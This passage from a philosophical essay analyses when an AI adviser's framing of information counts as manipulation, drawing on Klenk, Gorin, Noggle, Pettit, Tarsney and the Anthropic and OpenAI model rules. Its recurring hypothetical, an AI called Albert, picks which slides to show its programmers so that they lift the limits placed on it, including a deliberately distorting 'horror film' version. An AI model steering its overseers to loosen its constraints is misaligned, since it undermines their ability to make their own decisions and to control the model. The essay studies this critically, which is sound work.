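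Klenk also considers a cafeteria manager manipulative for promoting healthy food by moving it, since the manager chose the layout because it works. This would apply equally to Carolyn and Bill, so Bill couldn't answer his customers' complaint just by learning what the other layouts do.

Klenk first stated the test as a conditional: if the method had not revealed reasons, the influencer would have chosen a different one. This holds for an honest persuader but not for a manipulator. Suppose Albert shows the programmers the deadline version of the slides because it wants them to lift the limits. If it would still have shown that version had the slides confused them but been just as likely to get the limits lifted, it manipulated them, even though the actual slides were clear and true.

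But Albert could satisfy the conditional and still steer the programmers. It could discard every version that explains the situation badly, then pick whichever of the rest leads to the decision it wants. Albert satisfies the conditional because it would have discarded the deadline version if that version had been confusing, but its preference still determined which good explanation the programmers saw.

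Klenk noticed a related difficulty. He thinks someone who could influence Mr Spock only by sending him written proofs could still manipulate him, even though they would have to use a method that reveals reasons. So he added the condition that the chosen method must in fact reveal reasons. This doesn't seem to help, because the proofs do reveal reasons. The condition also seems to make an honest teacher a manipulator if her diagram happens to confuse the class.

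Klenk's later version, in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024), avoids the problem with the teacher by describing manipulation as influence that aims to be effective but isn't explained by the aim of revealing reasons. The teacher chose her diagram to reveal reasons, so she does not count as manipulating anyone. Whether Albert does depends on which choice needs explaining. The aim of revealing reasons explains why Albert showed a clear version rather than a confusing one, but not why it showed the deadline version rather than the committee version, the choice that settled what the programmers did.

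So the process reply needs a strict reading of Klenk's test. The conclusion the adviser predicts must play no part in why it chose this presentation over any other, including others that would have explained the matter equally well.

### Systems without intentions

Some people doubt that AI systems have aims, in which case a test of the adviser's aims would never apply to them. Klenk's answer begins with a website owner who uses software to try several designs and automatically install the most successful one. That design might trick customers or wear them down. Klenk says that the owner, who never meant to trick anybody, may still count as manipulating customers because of indifference to how the design gets its results.

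When no person's intention can explain an influence, Klenk suggests looking at its function. A video site's prompt to watch another clip, for example, may serve to keep people watching rather than to show them a reason to watch. On this view, such a site manipulates its users even if nothing in it has intentions.

The function of an AI system's wording depends partly on how the system selected it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, a second model sometimes picked the most promising of at least 12 draft replies, and the function of that step was to change people's minds. If the second model had picked the draft that readers would understand best, the function would have been to inform them, even though both procedures might sometimes have picked the same draft.

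So nobody can reliably identify manipulation from the words alone. Klenk's example is "you promised to give it to me!", which could be part of a guilt trip or an ordinary reminder. The process reply therefore makes sense for systems without intentions, but anyone applying it has to know how the system arrived at its words.

### The understanding rule

Let u(p) measure how well the listener would understand the matter after presentation p, and let c(p) again be the conclusion she would draw. Under the understanding rule, the adviser chooses a p in P with the highest u(p) and gives no weight to c(p).

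The adviser can still model the listener under this rule, and it has to, because it can't estimate u(p) without predicting what she will find confusing. But it can't let the conclusion affect its choice. One way to check is to imagine that the presentations kept their scores for understanding but swapped the conclusions they lead to. An adviser that followed the rule would choose the same presentation as before.

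This already prevents a good deal of steering. Suppose a listener has time to read only three of ten cases, and six of the ten support conclusion A while four support B. If u measures how accurately she pictures the whole set, the adviser should show her two cases for A and one for B, even if it would prefer her to accept B. If 98 cases support A and two support B, it should show her three for A. An adviser that follows the rule gives up its power to lead her to either answer, at least when the evidence is lopsided.

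The rule is less helpful with Albert's slides. Suppose Albert measures understanding by the share of factual questions that the programmers could answer correctly afterwards, half of them about the contract and half about the danger from Bertram. With invented scores, its options might look like this:

| Version | Contract | Danger | Average | What the programmers do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.90 | Refer the matter to the committee |
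| Deadline | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 | Lift the limits |
| Horror film | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Lift the limits |

The rule excludes the horror-film version however Albert weights the two subjects, because that version does worse than both of the others on each subject. But the committee and deadline versions tie at 0.90 and lead to opposite decisions, so whatever Albert uses to break the tie will determine what the programmers do.

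A slight change in the measure could also change what the programmers do. If questions about the danger made up 51% of the score instead of 50%, the deadline version would get 0.9012 and the committee version 0.8988. Under the rule, Albert would then show the deadline version, and the programmers would lift the limits. At 49%, they would go to the committee.

It is hard to see what could make 50% the right weight. The programmers have to decide how much the danger matters compared with the contract, so saying that it matters more doesn't justify giving it more weight. Whoever designs the measure of understanding could end up making that decision for them.

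Exact ties may be rare, but an adviser with many possible presentations will often find several whose scores it can't reliably tell apart. Suppose ten presentations score within the margin of error of the best one, and each is equally likely, independently of the others, to lead to either of two decisions. The chance that all ten lead to the same decision is 1 in 512. The choice of presentation would matter less on a lopsided question, because listeners who understood the question well would mostly reach the same conclusion.

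Albert could break the tie with a convention, such as putting older facts first. The programmers signed the contract before Bertram existed, so they would see the committee version. If Albert adopted this convention today, knowing which decision it would lead to, it might be choosing that decision indirectly. Albert would have a much better defence if it had adopted the convention before it knew about the case and had kept to it ever since.

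Even then, a convention of putting older facts first might favour existing commitments over new dangers, and whoever set it up might have foreseen that. Drawing lots would avoid this bias but raise other problems. Still, the adviser can use either method without aiming to favour a conclusion. A tie shows that the understanding rule is incomplete, which is a much smaller fault than incoherence.

### Explaining without aiming at a verdict

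The understanding rule assumes that an adviser can care about what the listener understands without caring about what she concludes. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes considers an AI that gives people relevant information but has no opinion about what they end up wanting. He thinks this fits ordinary ideas about manipulation well, but he rejects it because he expects the most important use of advanced AI to be discovering difficult truths, especially about AI itself, and explaining them to people.

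Byrnes wants such an AI to behave like a "disagreeable nerd" who notices where people are confused and works out how to correct them. To do this, the AI must plan how to change what the listener believes. Since beliefs and desires are entangled, the plan will also affect what she wants.

He is right that a good explainer can't be indifferent to every conclusion. In mathematics, understanding an argument often includes accepting its conclusion. A teacher who proves to her class that there are infinitely many prime numbers wants them to believe it. If a pupil follows each line and still thinks there might be a largest prime, he hasn't understood the proof.

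But the adviser can restrict its aim to beliefs that anyone who understood the matter would share. Albert may plan as carefully as it likes to make the programmers understand exponential growth, because someone who gets that wrong has misunderstood the situation. Two people could, however, answer every factual question about the danger and the contract correctly and still disagree about whether the danger justifies breaking the programmers' promise.

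The two aims would lead the adviser to stop at different points. Suppose the programmers can explain the danger, the purpose of the contract and the best case for each decision, and are leaning towards the committee. An adviser that aimed at understanding would stop there, while one that aimed at getting the limits lifted would keep going.

However, an adviser with a firm opinion may be tempted to treat disagreement as confusion. Albert might think that if the programmers really understood how fast Bertram was improving, they wouldn't wait for a committee. That could be true, and is more likely to be when the adviser knows far more than its listener. To guard against this temptation, the adviser needs a measure of understanding that people on both sides would accept. They might agree, for example, that someone understands the opposing view if she can state it in a way its supporters recognise.

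People won't always agree on whether someone has understood the facts. If a person learns how pigs live on a factory farm and feels nothing, some will say that she understands but doesn't care, and others that she hasn't fully understood. An adviser would have to take a side on this before it could apply the rule. Byrnes's objection succeeds in such cases, and also against any demand that an adviser ignore what its listener believes. It doesn't show that an adviser must aim for a particular conclusion whenever it explains something difficult.

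### Would the adviser be willing to explain its choice?

Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea also judge influence by the intentions behind it, but they add a way of testing those intentions. They start from two conditions and hold that an adviser who meets both isn't manipulating anyone. The adviser must offer reasons that it regards as suitable support for the claim, even if it has other reasons for rejecting the claim. It must also intend to give relevant and truthful information, and not hide information that bears on its own intentions.

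An adviser can give bad reasons without manipulating anyone. Suppose a man urges a friend to get vaccinated against COVID-19 because none of his vaccinated friends has tested positive. He is persuading his friend if he finds this weak evidence convincing, but manipulating him if he thinks it worthless and uses it because it works. Predicting the result doesn't make advice manipulative either. Someone who truthfully tells two guests that a drink is unsweetened tea hasn't manipulated either of them, even if he knows that one will take it and the other will refuse.

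The content of both of Albert's versions passes, since Albert thinks the contract and the danger are real reasons. The order of the slides is harder to judge, because it influences the programmers without giving them a reason. Dowding and Oprea include in this category the layout of a cafeteria and the order of names on a ballot. They regard such influence as generally manipulative, though often only mildly, unless the people it affects can tell what it is for.

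To judge how manipulative an influence is, they imagine what the influencer would say if it were completely open. They consider how embarrassed the influencer would be to say it, and whether the people affected would feel manipulated if they heard it. A cafeteria could comfortably announce that it puts healthy food at eye level because customers tend to choose what they see there and it wants them to eat well. A supermarket would be less comfortable announcing that it had sold the same position to the highest bidder.

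If Albert had used its convention, it could tell the programmers with little embarrassment that the two versions explained the matter equally well, that it knew they would lead to different decisions, and that it put the older facts first because it always does. The programmers might be disturbed to learn that their decision depended on the order of some slides, and might ask to see the other version. But they would have learned something about their own judgement, and they would have no obvious complaint about Albert's motive.

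So a choice between equally good framings can pass the disclosure test if it is fully disclosed. But it would also have passed if Albert's convention had been to put the newest facts first, and then the programmers would have lifted the limits. Albert can therefore use the test to rule out manipulation, but not to decide which version to show.

The embarrassment part of the test is also unreliable for AI systems, which may not feel embarrassment. It isn't entirely reliable for people either, since Dowding and Oprea themselves note, when discussing a similar test by Thaler and Sunstein, that some governments seem comfortable defending very manipulative policies. The listener's likely reaction is probably better evidence.

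An Albert that steers openly is a harder case. Before showing the deadline version, it tells the programmers that it thinks they should lift the limits and that it has put the date first to make them more likely to agree. Dowding and Oprea hold that a cafeteria that makes its layout and purpose clear isn't manipulating its customers, so this Albert would probably pass too. That seems reasonable if the programmers can use the warning to correct for the order, but they may not be able to. Most of the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment already knew about framing effects, and the wording still influenced them.

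An adviser that is open in this way is honest about its aim, but the aim isn't neutral. Under the strict reading of Klenk's test, Albert would still be manipulating the programmers.

### What AI developers' rules permit

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude, but accepts that the models might not always live up to it. The January 2026 version defines manipulation as trying to influence people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". It allows and forbids much the same methods as the rule in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. It explicitly permits accurate and relevant appeals to emotion, and forbids exploiting biases.

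Under Anthropic's rules against deception, Claude must not try to create a false impression, even through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading framing. It should also offer balanced perspectives where relevant and be wary of promoting its own views, partly because it talks to so many people that even a slight influence on each could have a large effect on society.

Neither the committee version nor the deadline version creates a false impression, so Albert could show either without breaking the rule on deception. Whether it breaks the rule on manipulation seems to depend on why it chose that version. Albert would be exploiting a bias if it put the date first because the programmers give too much weight to whatever they see first, but not if it was following a fixed convention, even if it knew about the bias. Anthropic's rules are therefore most naturally read as requiring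 something close to neutrality of aim, but they don't determine which version Albert should show.

Anthropic allows Claude to choose its words for reasons other than helping people understand. In one of its examples, someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't necessarily say that nothing could have been done, but it could point out that things look clearer in hindsight and that the owner's grief reflects how much they cared. Anthropic describes this as choosing what to emphasise, and how to frame it, compassionately.

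The owner might conclude from the gentle answer that they had made an understandable mistake, and from a blunt account of the missed symptoms that they had been negligent. If the blunt account explained the illness slightly better, the understanding rule would require it. Most people would probably prefer Anthropic's answer, and it seems a mistake to call it manipulative. But if an adviser may choose its emphasis out of kindness, someone has to say which other aims it may act on, and a general rule against manipulation doesn't specify them.

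OpenAI came close to stating neutrality of aim in February 2025, when it announced updated rules and said that its models should avoid "steering users with an agenda" and default to objectivity. An adviser without an agenda could still show the programmers either version. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October 2025 edition of those rules, which the company has since revised, also commits it to not letting anyone use the models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy.

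Under the October edition, a model should default to inaction when two of its highest-level principles conflict. This is sensible when acting might help someone build a weapon, but it wouldn't help Albert, whose silence isn't neutral either. Anthropic's warning to Claude not to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe fits Albert's position better.

Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and choose its answer as a policy for all of them. The company's examples mostly concern requests that could be dangerous, but the exercise also applies to ties. Suppose 1,000 people ask whether to leave a secure job for a riskier one, and for 200 of them the decision depends on which job Claude describes first. If Claude always describes their current job first, and this makes those 200 stay, it will have kept 200 people in their jobs without intending to.

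## Judging the influence by whether the listener responds to reasons

If Claude always describes a person's current job before the new one, and 200 people stay because of that order, the effect on them could be mild or very serious. Perhaps both jobs suited them about equally well, and they would have left at once if the new job had paid twice as much. Or perhaps they would have stayed in whichever job Claude described first, even one that was making them ill. Claude's aims could be the same in both cases, so we can't distinguish the cases by examining its aims. Another reply to the problem is that an adviser doesn't manipulate a listener who is still responding properly to the reasons when she reaches her conclusion.

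### What it is to respond to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the best-known account of this ability in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), a book about when people are morally responsible for what they do. They look at the process that actually leads to an action, such as deliberation or an overwhelming craving, and consider what the same process would have led to if the person's reasons had been different. Someone who decides to catch a train after thinking it over would probably have stayed at home if a friend had needed her, while someone who catches it under hypnosis would have gone even if a friend had needed her.

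Fischer and Ravizza separate the ability to recognise reasons from the ability to act on them. A responsible person must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that other people can understand. She fails this requirement if she thinks £1,000 is too much for a concert ticket but sees no problem with paying £2,000. The requirement for acting on reasons is much weaker, because it is met if there is some situation in which the same process would lead her to act on a good enough reason to do otherwise.

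A famous example by Harry Frankfurt supports the compatibilist view that a predictable choice can still be one's own. A man called Black can take control of Jones's brain if Jones is about to make a choice that Black dislikes. Black never has to, because Jones decides by himself to do what Black wants. Jones couldn't have done anything else, but his own deliberation led to the choice and would have led toward a different one if his reasons had been different.

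But Fischer and Ravizza were setting a standard for responsibility, and it is too low for advice. A gambler who would leave the casino only if it caught fire might still be responsible for his losses, and the casino might still have manipulated him.

A person's history matters too. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* discusses two killers, Chuck and Sally, who are similarly able to recognise and respond to reasons. Many people hold Chuck responsible but not Sally, because other people manipulated her beforehand. Fischer and Ravizza therefore hold a person responsible only if the process behind the action is also the person's own. So an adviser that reshaped a listener's values couldn't excuse itself on the grounds that she reasoned flawlessly from the new ones.

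### Changing the reasons and changing the frame

We can test whether a listener responds to reasons in two ways. In the reasons check, we change the facts that bear on the decision but not the presentation. Her conclusion should change once the facts clearly support a different one. In the framing check, we change the presentation but not the facts, and her conclusion should stay the same.

Suppose we could rerun the Albert case with different forecasts of when Bertram will overtake Albert, and each version of the slides always gave the true forecast. The programmers might decide as follows:

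| Bertram overtakes Albert | Committee version | Deadline version | Horror-film version |
|---|---|---|---|
| In ten years | Refer to committee | Refer to committee | Lift the limits |
| In three months | Refer to committee | Lift the limits | Lift the limits |
| Tonight | Lift the limits | Lift the limits | Lift the limits |

The programmers pass the reasons check with either the committee version or the deadline version, because they lift the limits if the danger is near enough and go to the committee if it is remote. They fail the framing check when Bertram is three months away. Their decision in that case depended on the order of the slides, but it also depended on the danger, and a different forecast could have changed it. The failure therefore does not show that Albert bypassed their reasons.

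With the horror-film version, they lift the limits even if Bertram is ten years behind. The norm against manipulation can therefore still constrain an adviser whose choice of wording decides the outcome. Although every version Albert could give affects the decision, it can avoid versions that stop the decision from depending on the facts.

Passing the reasons check is a matter of degree. Suppose we score the case for lifting the limits from 0 to 100, and the programmers lift them if the score is above 60 after seeing the committee version, or above 40 after seeing the deadline version. Albert's choice of version then matters only for scores between 40 and 60. If the thresholds were 95 and 5, the programmers would still respond a little to the facts under each version, but Albert could get either decision in nearly every case. The wider the gap between the thresholds, the closer Albert comes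 to controlling the decision in every case, rather than only where the reasons are balanced.

Framing experiments often include only the framing check. Many of the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested would presumably have failed it, since the wording greatly changed how many chose the risky programme. But hardly any of them would still have chosen that programme if its chance of saving everybody had been one in a million instead of one in three.

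The reasons check is harder to apply when an adviser chooses which examples to show, because different facts give it different examples to choose from. We have to hold its method of choosing fixed as we vary the facts. The listener who counts three hand-picked cases responds to every case she sees, but an adviser that favours B can get her to accept B whether 2 or 98 cases in a hundred support it. So we have to apply the check to the adviser and the listener together.

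### Manipulation as making someone respond badly

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes a doctor who uses framing to get a patient to turn down a treatment. Ms Jackson is ninety and has about six months to live. Her doctor thinks treating one of her minor illnesses would waste scarce resources, and doesn't intend to do it. But she wants the treatment, because she believes nothing that might improve her health or extend her life is futile. He tells her truthfully that 10% of patients don't survive the treatment, rather than that 90% do, and she decides it is too risky.

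Ms Jackson's own values favour the treatment, but the doctor's wording leads her away from it. Several philosophers define manipulation in a way that fits this case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gorin suggested in 2018 that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Massimo Renzo (2025) holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she fails to do what she has reason to do, or does it for the wrong reason. On his account, manipulators use people's ability to reason rather than switching it off, as Iago does when he leaves a handkerchief for Othello to draw conclusions from.

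Robert Noggle's 2025 account builds on his earlier view of manipulation as trickery. He now holds that manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake, either by tricking her or by pressing her to act against her own better judgement (akrasia). If a man sulks until his friend comes out with him, she may go while still thinking she ought to stay at home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether manipulative pressure works this way, and it may not always. The friend might reasonably decide that a quiet evening isn't worth a quarrel. She would then have made no mistake, but he would still have put manipulative pressure on her.

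If the forecast of three months leaves the programmers' decision open, neither of Albert's clear versions leads them into a mistake. Renzo and Noggle would then have little reason to call either one manipulative, though they could still condemn the horror-film version. This is a better result than under the broad definitions, which implied that Albert couldn't avoid manipulating people.

A framing effect can even help someone respond to her reasons. Gorin imagines a severely depressed patient who can't bring herself to make the choice that her considered judgements support. Her doctor words the options so that she makes that choice. Gorin thinks this is manipulation but isn't wrong. On Noggle's account, it would be hard to count this as manipulation unless the wording worked by causing some smaller mistake.

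All these accounts also have to specify which reasons they mean. In another of Gorin's cases, Jacques believes that without God, life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, gives him the best arguments against God's existence, and Jacques is convinced and kills himself. Jacques responded to the reasons he had according to his own beliefs, but he probably had good reasons to live whatever he believed about God. Judging listeners by their own beliefs lets an adviser exploit any bad premise they hold. The alternative is to judge them by the reasons they really have, but then the adviser has to decide what those are, and it may mistake ordinary disagreement for error.

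### When the frame is itself a reason

The framing check assumes that rewording the facts leaves the listener's reasons unchanged. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie questioned this in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (2006). Two logically equivalent descriptions can convey different information, because the listener may learn something from the speaker's choice between them. People tend to describe things in terms of whatever has increased from some starting point, so they are more likely to call a glass half full if it was empty before. When a doctor says that 90% of patients survive, a patient might therefore reasonably infer that survival is better than with the usual alternative. Sher and McKenzie argue that a framing effect is evidence of irrationality only if listeners can infer nothing relevant from the choice of frame.

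The philosopher Neil Levy goes further and argues that many nudges work by giving people reasons. On his view, people treat a frame, a default option or a place at the top of a list as an implicit recommendation, which is often sensible to follow. Levy discusses an experiment in which lung specialists considered whether a patient should have a scan. When nobody had ordered one, 54% ordered it. When told that somebody already had, 71% let it go ahead. The original researchers called this a bias, but Levy points out that another doctor's decision is evidence about what the patient needs.

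This defence is less convincing when an adviser can choose any frame it likes. Suppose 100 out of 200 new treatments are better than the old ones, and doctors describe 80 of those 100 in terms of survival, but only 30 of the other 100. A patient who hears about survival should therefore put the chance that the treatment is better at 80 in 110, or about 73%.

Suppose an adviser wants patients to accept every treatment, and predicts that they will if it talks about survival. It uses that frame for all 200, so patients can learn nothing from the frame, and the chance that a treatment is better is still 50%. A patient who still believes it is 73% is mistaken, and the adviser caused the mistake by exploiting a habit that works well with ordinary doctors. Patients can learn about the facts from an adviser's choice of frame only if the adviser would have been less likely to choose it had the facts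 been different.

If the adviser instead uses the survival frame only for treatments it considers worth having, the frame carries information about the adviser's opinion. Levy's defence then works as long as the adviser's judgement is good and the patient understands the hint. But the adviser could also recommend the treatment openly. If that would influence her just as much, the frame was probably working as a recommendation. If the frame would influence her more, it must also be affecting her in some other way, which Levy's argument doesn't cover.

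The same point complicates the idea that Albert could break a tie with a convention of putting older facts first. Under that convention, the order of the slides wouldn't reflect Albert's opinion, but the programmers might still take the contract's prominent place as a hint that Albert thinks they should keep to it. Albert would have to tell them about the convention to prevent this mistake.

### Sensible shortcuts

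Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, sympathises with Levy's argument but thinks it leaves out too much about how nudges work. A cigarette advertisement can draw attention to the fact that some attractive people smoke, which is no reason to buy cigarettes. Levy can reply that the mental process is misfiring, but we can't judge that reply without knowing more about what the process does when it works properly. Parmer suggests that nudges rely on rules of thumb, many of them good, and that people can set a rule aside when they see a better way to decide.

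One such rule is to take the first option that is good enough. Suppose a woman is looking for work, and four of the six jobs on an adviser's list would suit her. If she takes the first suitable job she reads about, the adviser can get her to take any of the four by listing it ahead of the other three. She passes the reasons check, because she would turn down a bad job wherever it appeared, but she fails the framing check. Her rule is still sensible if comparing all six jobs would take more time than it is worth.

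Parmer also worries that, because people can reason well while somebody nudges them, whoever designs the nudge can rely on that reasoning to bring them to the designer's own goal. An adviser that earned a commission on one of the four jobs, for example, would need the woman to be sensible enough to recognise that the job suited her. Her good reasoning would keep her from the two unsuitable jobs, but the adviser could still steer her towards the one it preferred among the rest.

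### Valuing one thing under two descriptions

José Luis Bermúdez thinks that it can be rational to respond to a frame even when it carries no information. In *Frame It Again* (2020), he discusses the Greek king Agamemnon, whose fleet can't sail to Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and his people. He would also rather fail them than murder his daughter. But he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

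Standard decision theory treats this as irrational, because Agamemnon ranks one act both above and below failing his people. Bermúdez replies that each description brings out something about the act that really matters, so it can be reasonable for Agamemnon to value it differently under each. This seems a plausible account of what it is like to face a terrible choice. The woman with the elderly father might value the same decision differently when she thinks of it as giving up her career than when she thinks of it as being with him in his last years.

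However, Agamemnon knows both descriptions and is moved by both. If an adviser mentioned only the career to the woman, and she decided before the other description occurred to her, she wouldn't be weighing the two. Bermúdez gives her a good reason to take both descriptions seriously, but gives the adviser no reason to choose one for her. Even if she considers both, she still has to choose what to do, and though it may be rational to be torn, that doesn't make it rational to do whatever the most recent description favours.

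### Good arguments and hidden purposes

Some manipulators use nothing but good reasons. Gorin imagines a man who plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. Until then, he gives you sensible advice and sound arguments to win your trust. He has to leave the country before he can tell the lie, so you only ever get good advice from him. In another case, a presidential candidate called Green cares only about cutting greenhouse gases, but most voters oppose her plans to cut them. She finds out which other policies are popular, argues for them persuasively and wins. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies are also the right ones, so the voters who supported her for those policies responded to good reasons.

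Gorin thinks that Green and the would-be liar are both manipulating people. If so, a listener can reason well and still be manipulated. The reasons check can explain part of what is wrong if we apply it to Green and the voters together. If the popular policies had been bad, Green would have campaigned for them in the same way, so it is partly luck that she gave voters good reasons.

But it isn't clear that good arguments alone persuade people in either case. You would be unlikely to trust the liar if he told you why he was being so helpful, and some voters might stop supporting Green if they knew that emissions were all she cared about. Both depend on people not knowing their purpose. Gorin's examples might therefore give little basis for calling an adviser manipulative if it gives good reasons and is open about why it gives them.

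A speaker can also hide a fact instead of a purpose. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes Anna, who wants to persuade Bob of her strong pro-choice view on abortion. She knows some facts about fetal development that he would probably count against it, but she thinks he would be wrong to, so she doesn't mention them. Breakey calls this rational manipulation, provided that Anna sincerely believes her view is justified and Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to leave things out. The definition doesn't cover a salesperson, because customers know to expect a one-sided case.

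Noggle's account may count Anna as a manipulator even if she is right about abortion and has saved Bob from a mistake. Bob probably assumes that she has told him whatever she thought he would find relevant. This assumption is false, and she is relying on it, although this mistake is about her rather than about abortion.

Breakey's own objection is that Anna uses her judgement in place of Bob's without his consent, and it holds even if Bob makes no mistake. Even someone who reasons far better than Bob has no right to run his thoughts or his life. There are practical objections too. Bob's new belief might collapse when he comes across the facts Anna left out, and if she is wrong, she has lost a chance to find out.

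Some benevolent omissions seem much less serious. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan describes a teacher who interests students in a subject by ignoring problems that might put beginners off. The students might come to share the teacher's goal if they saw the whole picture, but seeing it too early would stop them from getting that far. This looks more like patience than like Anna's silence, at least if the teacher explains the problems later.

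Breakey doesn't count framing, or putting the strongest points first, as rational manipulation, because speakers have limited time and must start somewhere. Deliberately burying a fact in the small print does count, and shortage of time becomes a weaker excuse as a conversation goes on. By this standard, neither the committee version nor the deadline version is rational manipulation, since both state the contract and the date plainly to the programmers. An AI system that can talk all day would have less excuse than most people for leaving a fact out, although its listener's patience would still limit what it could include.

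### Choosing for someone when no answer is a mistake

The woman with the elderly father could reasonably decide to give up work, to move him to a care home, or to leave him alone during the day. Suppose an adviser raises her three commitments in the order that leads her to give up work. It tells her nothing false and leaves nothing out, and she would have decided differently if her father had been healthier or if she had valued her job more. She hasn't made a mistake, so on Noggle's account the adviser hasn't manipulated her, even though the order it chose determined how she and her father will live.

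Renzo argues that someone who manipulates you for your own good still imposes an end on you, even if that end is your own happiness, because they don't leave you free to choose whether and how to pursue it. The adviser that wants the woman to give up work does something similar. But Renzo's definition of manipulation also requires that she respond badly to her reasons, and she doesn't.

The adviser's power over her might be a different kind of wrong. Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices as he pleases. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he wanted. Pettit counts manipulation as interference and agenda-fixing as manipulation, which is close to what the adviser does when it chooses the order of the woman's questions, though domination requires only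 the power to interfere.

This suggests a further check, in which we change what the adviser wants but keep the facts and the listener the same. If the woman would have moved her father to a care home had the adviser preferred that, her decision depends on the adviser's wishes as well as on her own reasons. If the adviser always raises questions in a fixed order, her decision depends on the order but not on the adviser's wishes. Her decision then passes the check, but only as long as the adviser chooses to keep to that order. Pettit would say that the adviser still dominates her if nobody can make it do so.

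So manipulation and domination can each occur without the other. A teenager who nags his parents for a new phone may manipulate them without dominating them, since they can refuse. An adviser may dominate its listeners without manipulating them if it follows a fair convention but could drop it at any time without their noticing.

Some philosophers would say that the label "manipulation" hardly matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. In the woman's case, that could be a right to settle open questions about her own life. Gibert's critics can ask whether we have independent grounds for believing in such a right, but it seems easier to defend than most. People generally resent it when a relative or an official makes such a choice for them, even one they could happily have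 made themselves.

It seems clearer to keep "manipulation" for when an adviser makes people respond badly to their reasons or relies on hiding something from them, and to use "domination" for the wrong that may remain when the adviser does neither. The two wrongs need different remedies. Albert can stop manipulating the programmers by giving up the horror-film version and telling them how it ordered the slides. But it would still have power over close decisions whichever honest version it showed, so the programmers would need some control over Albert, such as the ability to set its conventions themselves and check that it follows them.

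## Judging the outcome by what the listener would endorse on reflection

If the programmers set Albert's conventions themselves, its wishes no longer decide what they do, but the order of the slides still does. Another reply to the problem is to judge influence by what the listener ends up thinking, regardless of how the adviser chose its words. On this view, influence is manipulative if it moves her away from a reference point outside the conversation, such as what she would think after long and careful reflection.

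Most definitions of manipulation are based on the process of influence rather than the outcome. For example, Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as influence that subverts a person's reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts manipulation with honest argument, after which people "authentically endorse their new beliefs". If this is a test of the outcome, as it sounds, it is too easy to pass. The programmers would endorse going to the committee after seeing the committee version of the slides, and lifting the limits after seeing the deadline version. As Byrnes points out in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a brainwashed person would be very happy in hindsight about the brainwashing.

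On this reply, a presentation is manipulative if it leaves the listener further from the conclusion she would endorse on reflection than she would have been without the adviser. An adviser that knows what she would conclude from each presentation, and what she would endorse on reflection, can tell which presentations to avoid, so its foresight helps it comply. But it is difficult to find out what she would endorse on reflection.

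### If the adviser had done nothing

The simplest reference point is what would happen if the AI did nothing. Max Harms used it in 2024 when he tried to define mathematically an AI that stays open to correction by the person it serves. He wanted the AI to increase that person's power to get what they want without changing what they want. So he compared the values they would probably have under the AI's plan with the values they would probably have if the AI did nothing. He scored the similarity from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical) and multiplied it by the extra power to get the plan's total.

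Suppose one plan gives someone 10 units of extra power and leaves their values alone. Another gives them 20 units but includes lessons that change their values, lowering the similarity to their original values to 0.4. Multiplying power by similarity gives scores of 10 and 8, so the AI would skip the lessons.

Harms himself called this a bad choice. In a passage Byrnes quotes, he says it discourages an AI from helping people change in ways they would want on reflection, even through something "as benign as talking about the history of philosophy". Byrnes thinks the problem is worse, because a plain fact can also change what someone wants.

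Doing nothing is also a poor baseline when other people are trying to influence the listener. If she would fall for a propagandist without the AI's help, helping her to resist moves her away from the baseline. In the extreme, the AI might have to do the propagandist's work. Harms accepted this objection and suggested comparing her values only with what they would be if the AI froze for a minute or so. That would let it protect her when she asked, although a philosophy lesson would still count slightly against it. (He has since abandoned the whole formula because of a separate fault in how it measured power.)

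One of Harms's readers proposed an allowance of influence instead. If someone asked to learn philosophy, the AI could influence them about as much as such teaching usually does, but no more. This might stop an AI from converting someone who only asked for a lesson. But Albert's committee and deadline versions could exert equal, ordinary amounts of influence in opposite directions, and an allowance would permit both.

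Albert's case shows a problem with the baseline. If Albert shows the programmers nothing, they carry on as before, because they don't know about Bertram. If we compare their decisions with that baseline, both versions count as manipulative and only silence does not, which can't be right if they would be appalled to learn what Albert had kept from them. If we compare their values instead, probably neither version counts as manipulative, since the programmers care about the contract and the danger throughout.

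### Semi-ideal conditions

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, puts the reference point at what the listener would endorse in better circumstances. Someone is in semi-ideal conditions with respect to a question or choice if she has received all the available information relevant to it and has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult it is. Tarsney then defines two faults:

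- A statement is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs about it further from those she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions.
- A statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move her behaviour in that choice further from what she would endorse in those conditions.

"Available" information is what humanity has on record, for instance on the public internet. The listener has to receive it, but Tarsney doesn't assume that she reasons well or draws the right conclusions from it. To endorse a choice is to judge, from the semi-ideal position, that it is appropriate in her actual circumstances. The choice she endorses is usually the one she would make in that position, but not always. For example, a fully informed person has no reason to find out more, but she can see that her less informed self should.

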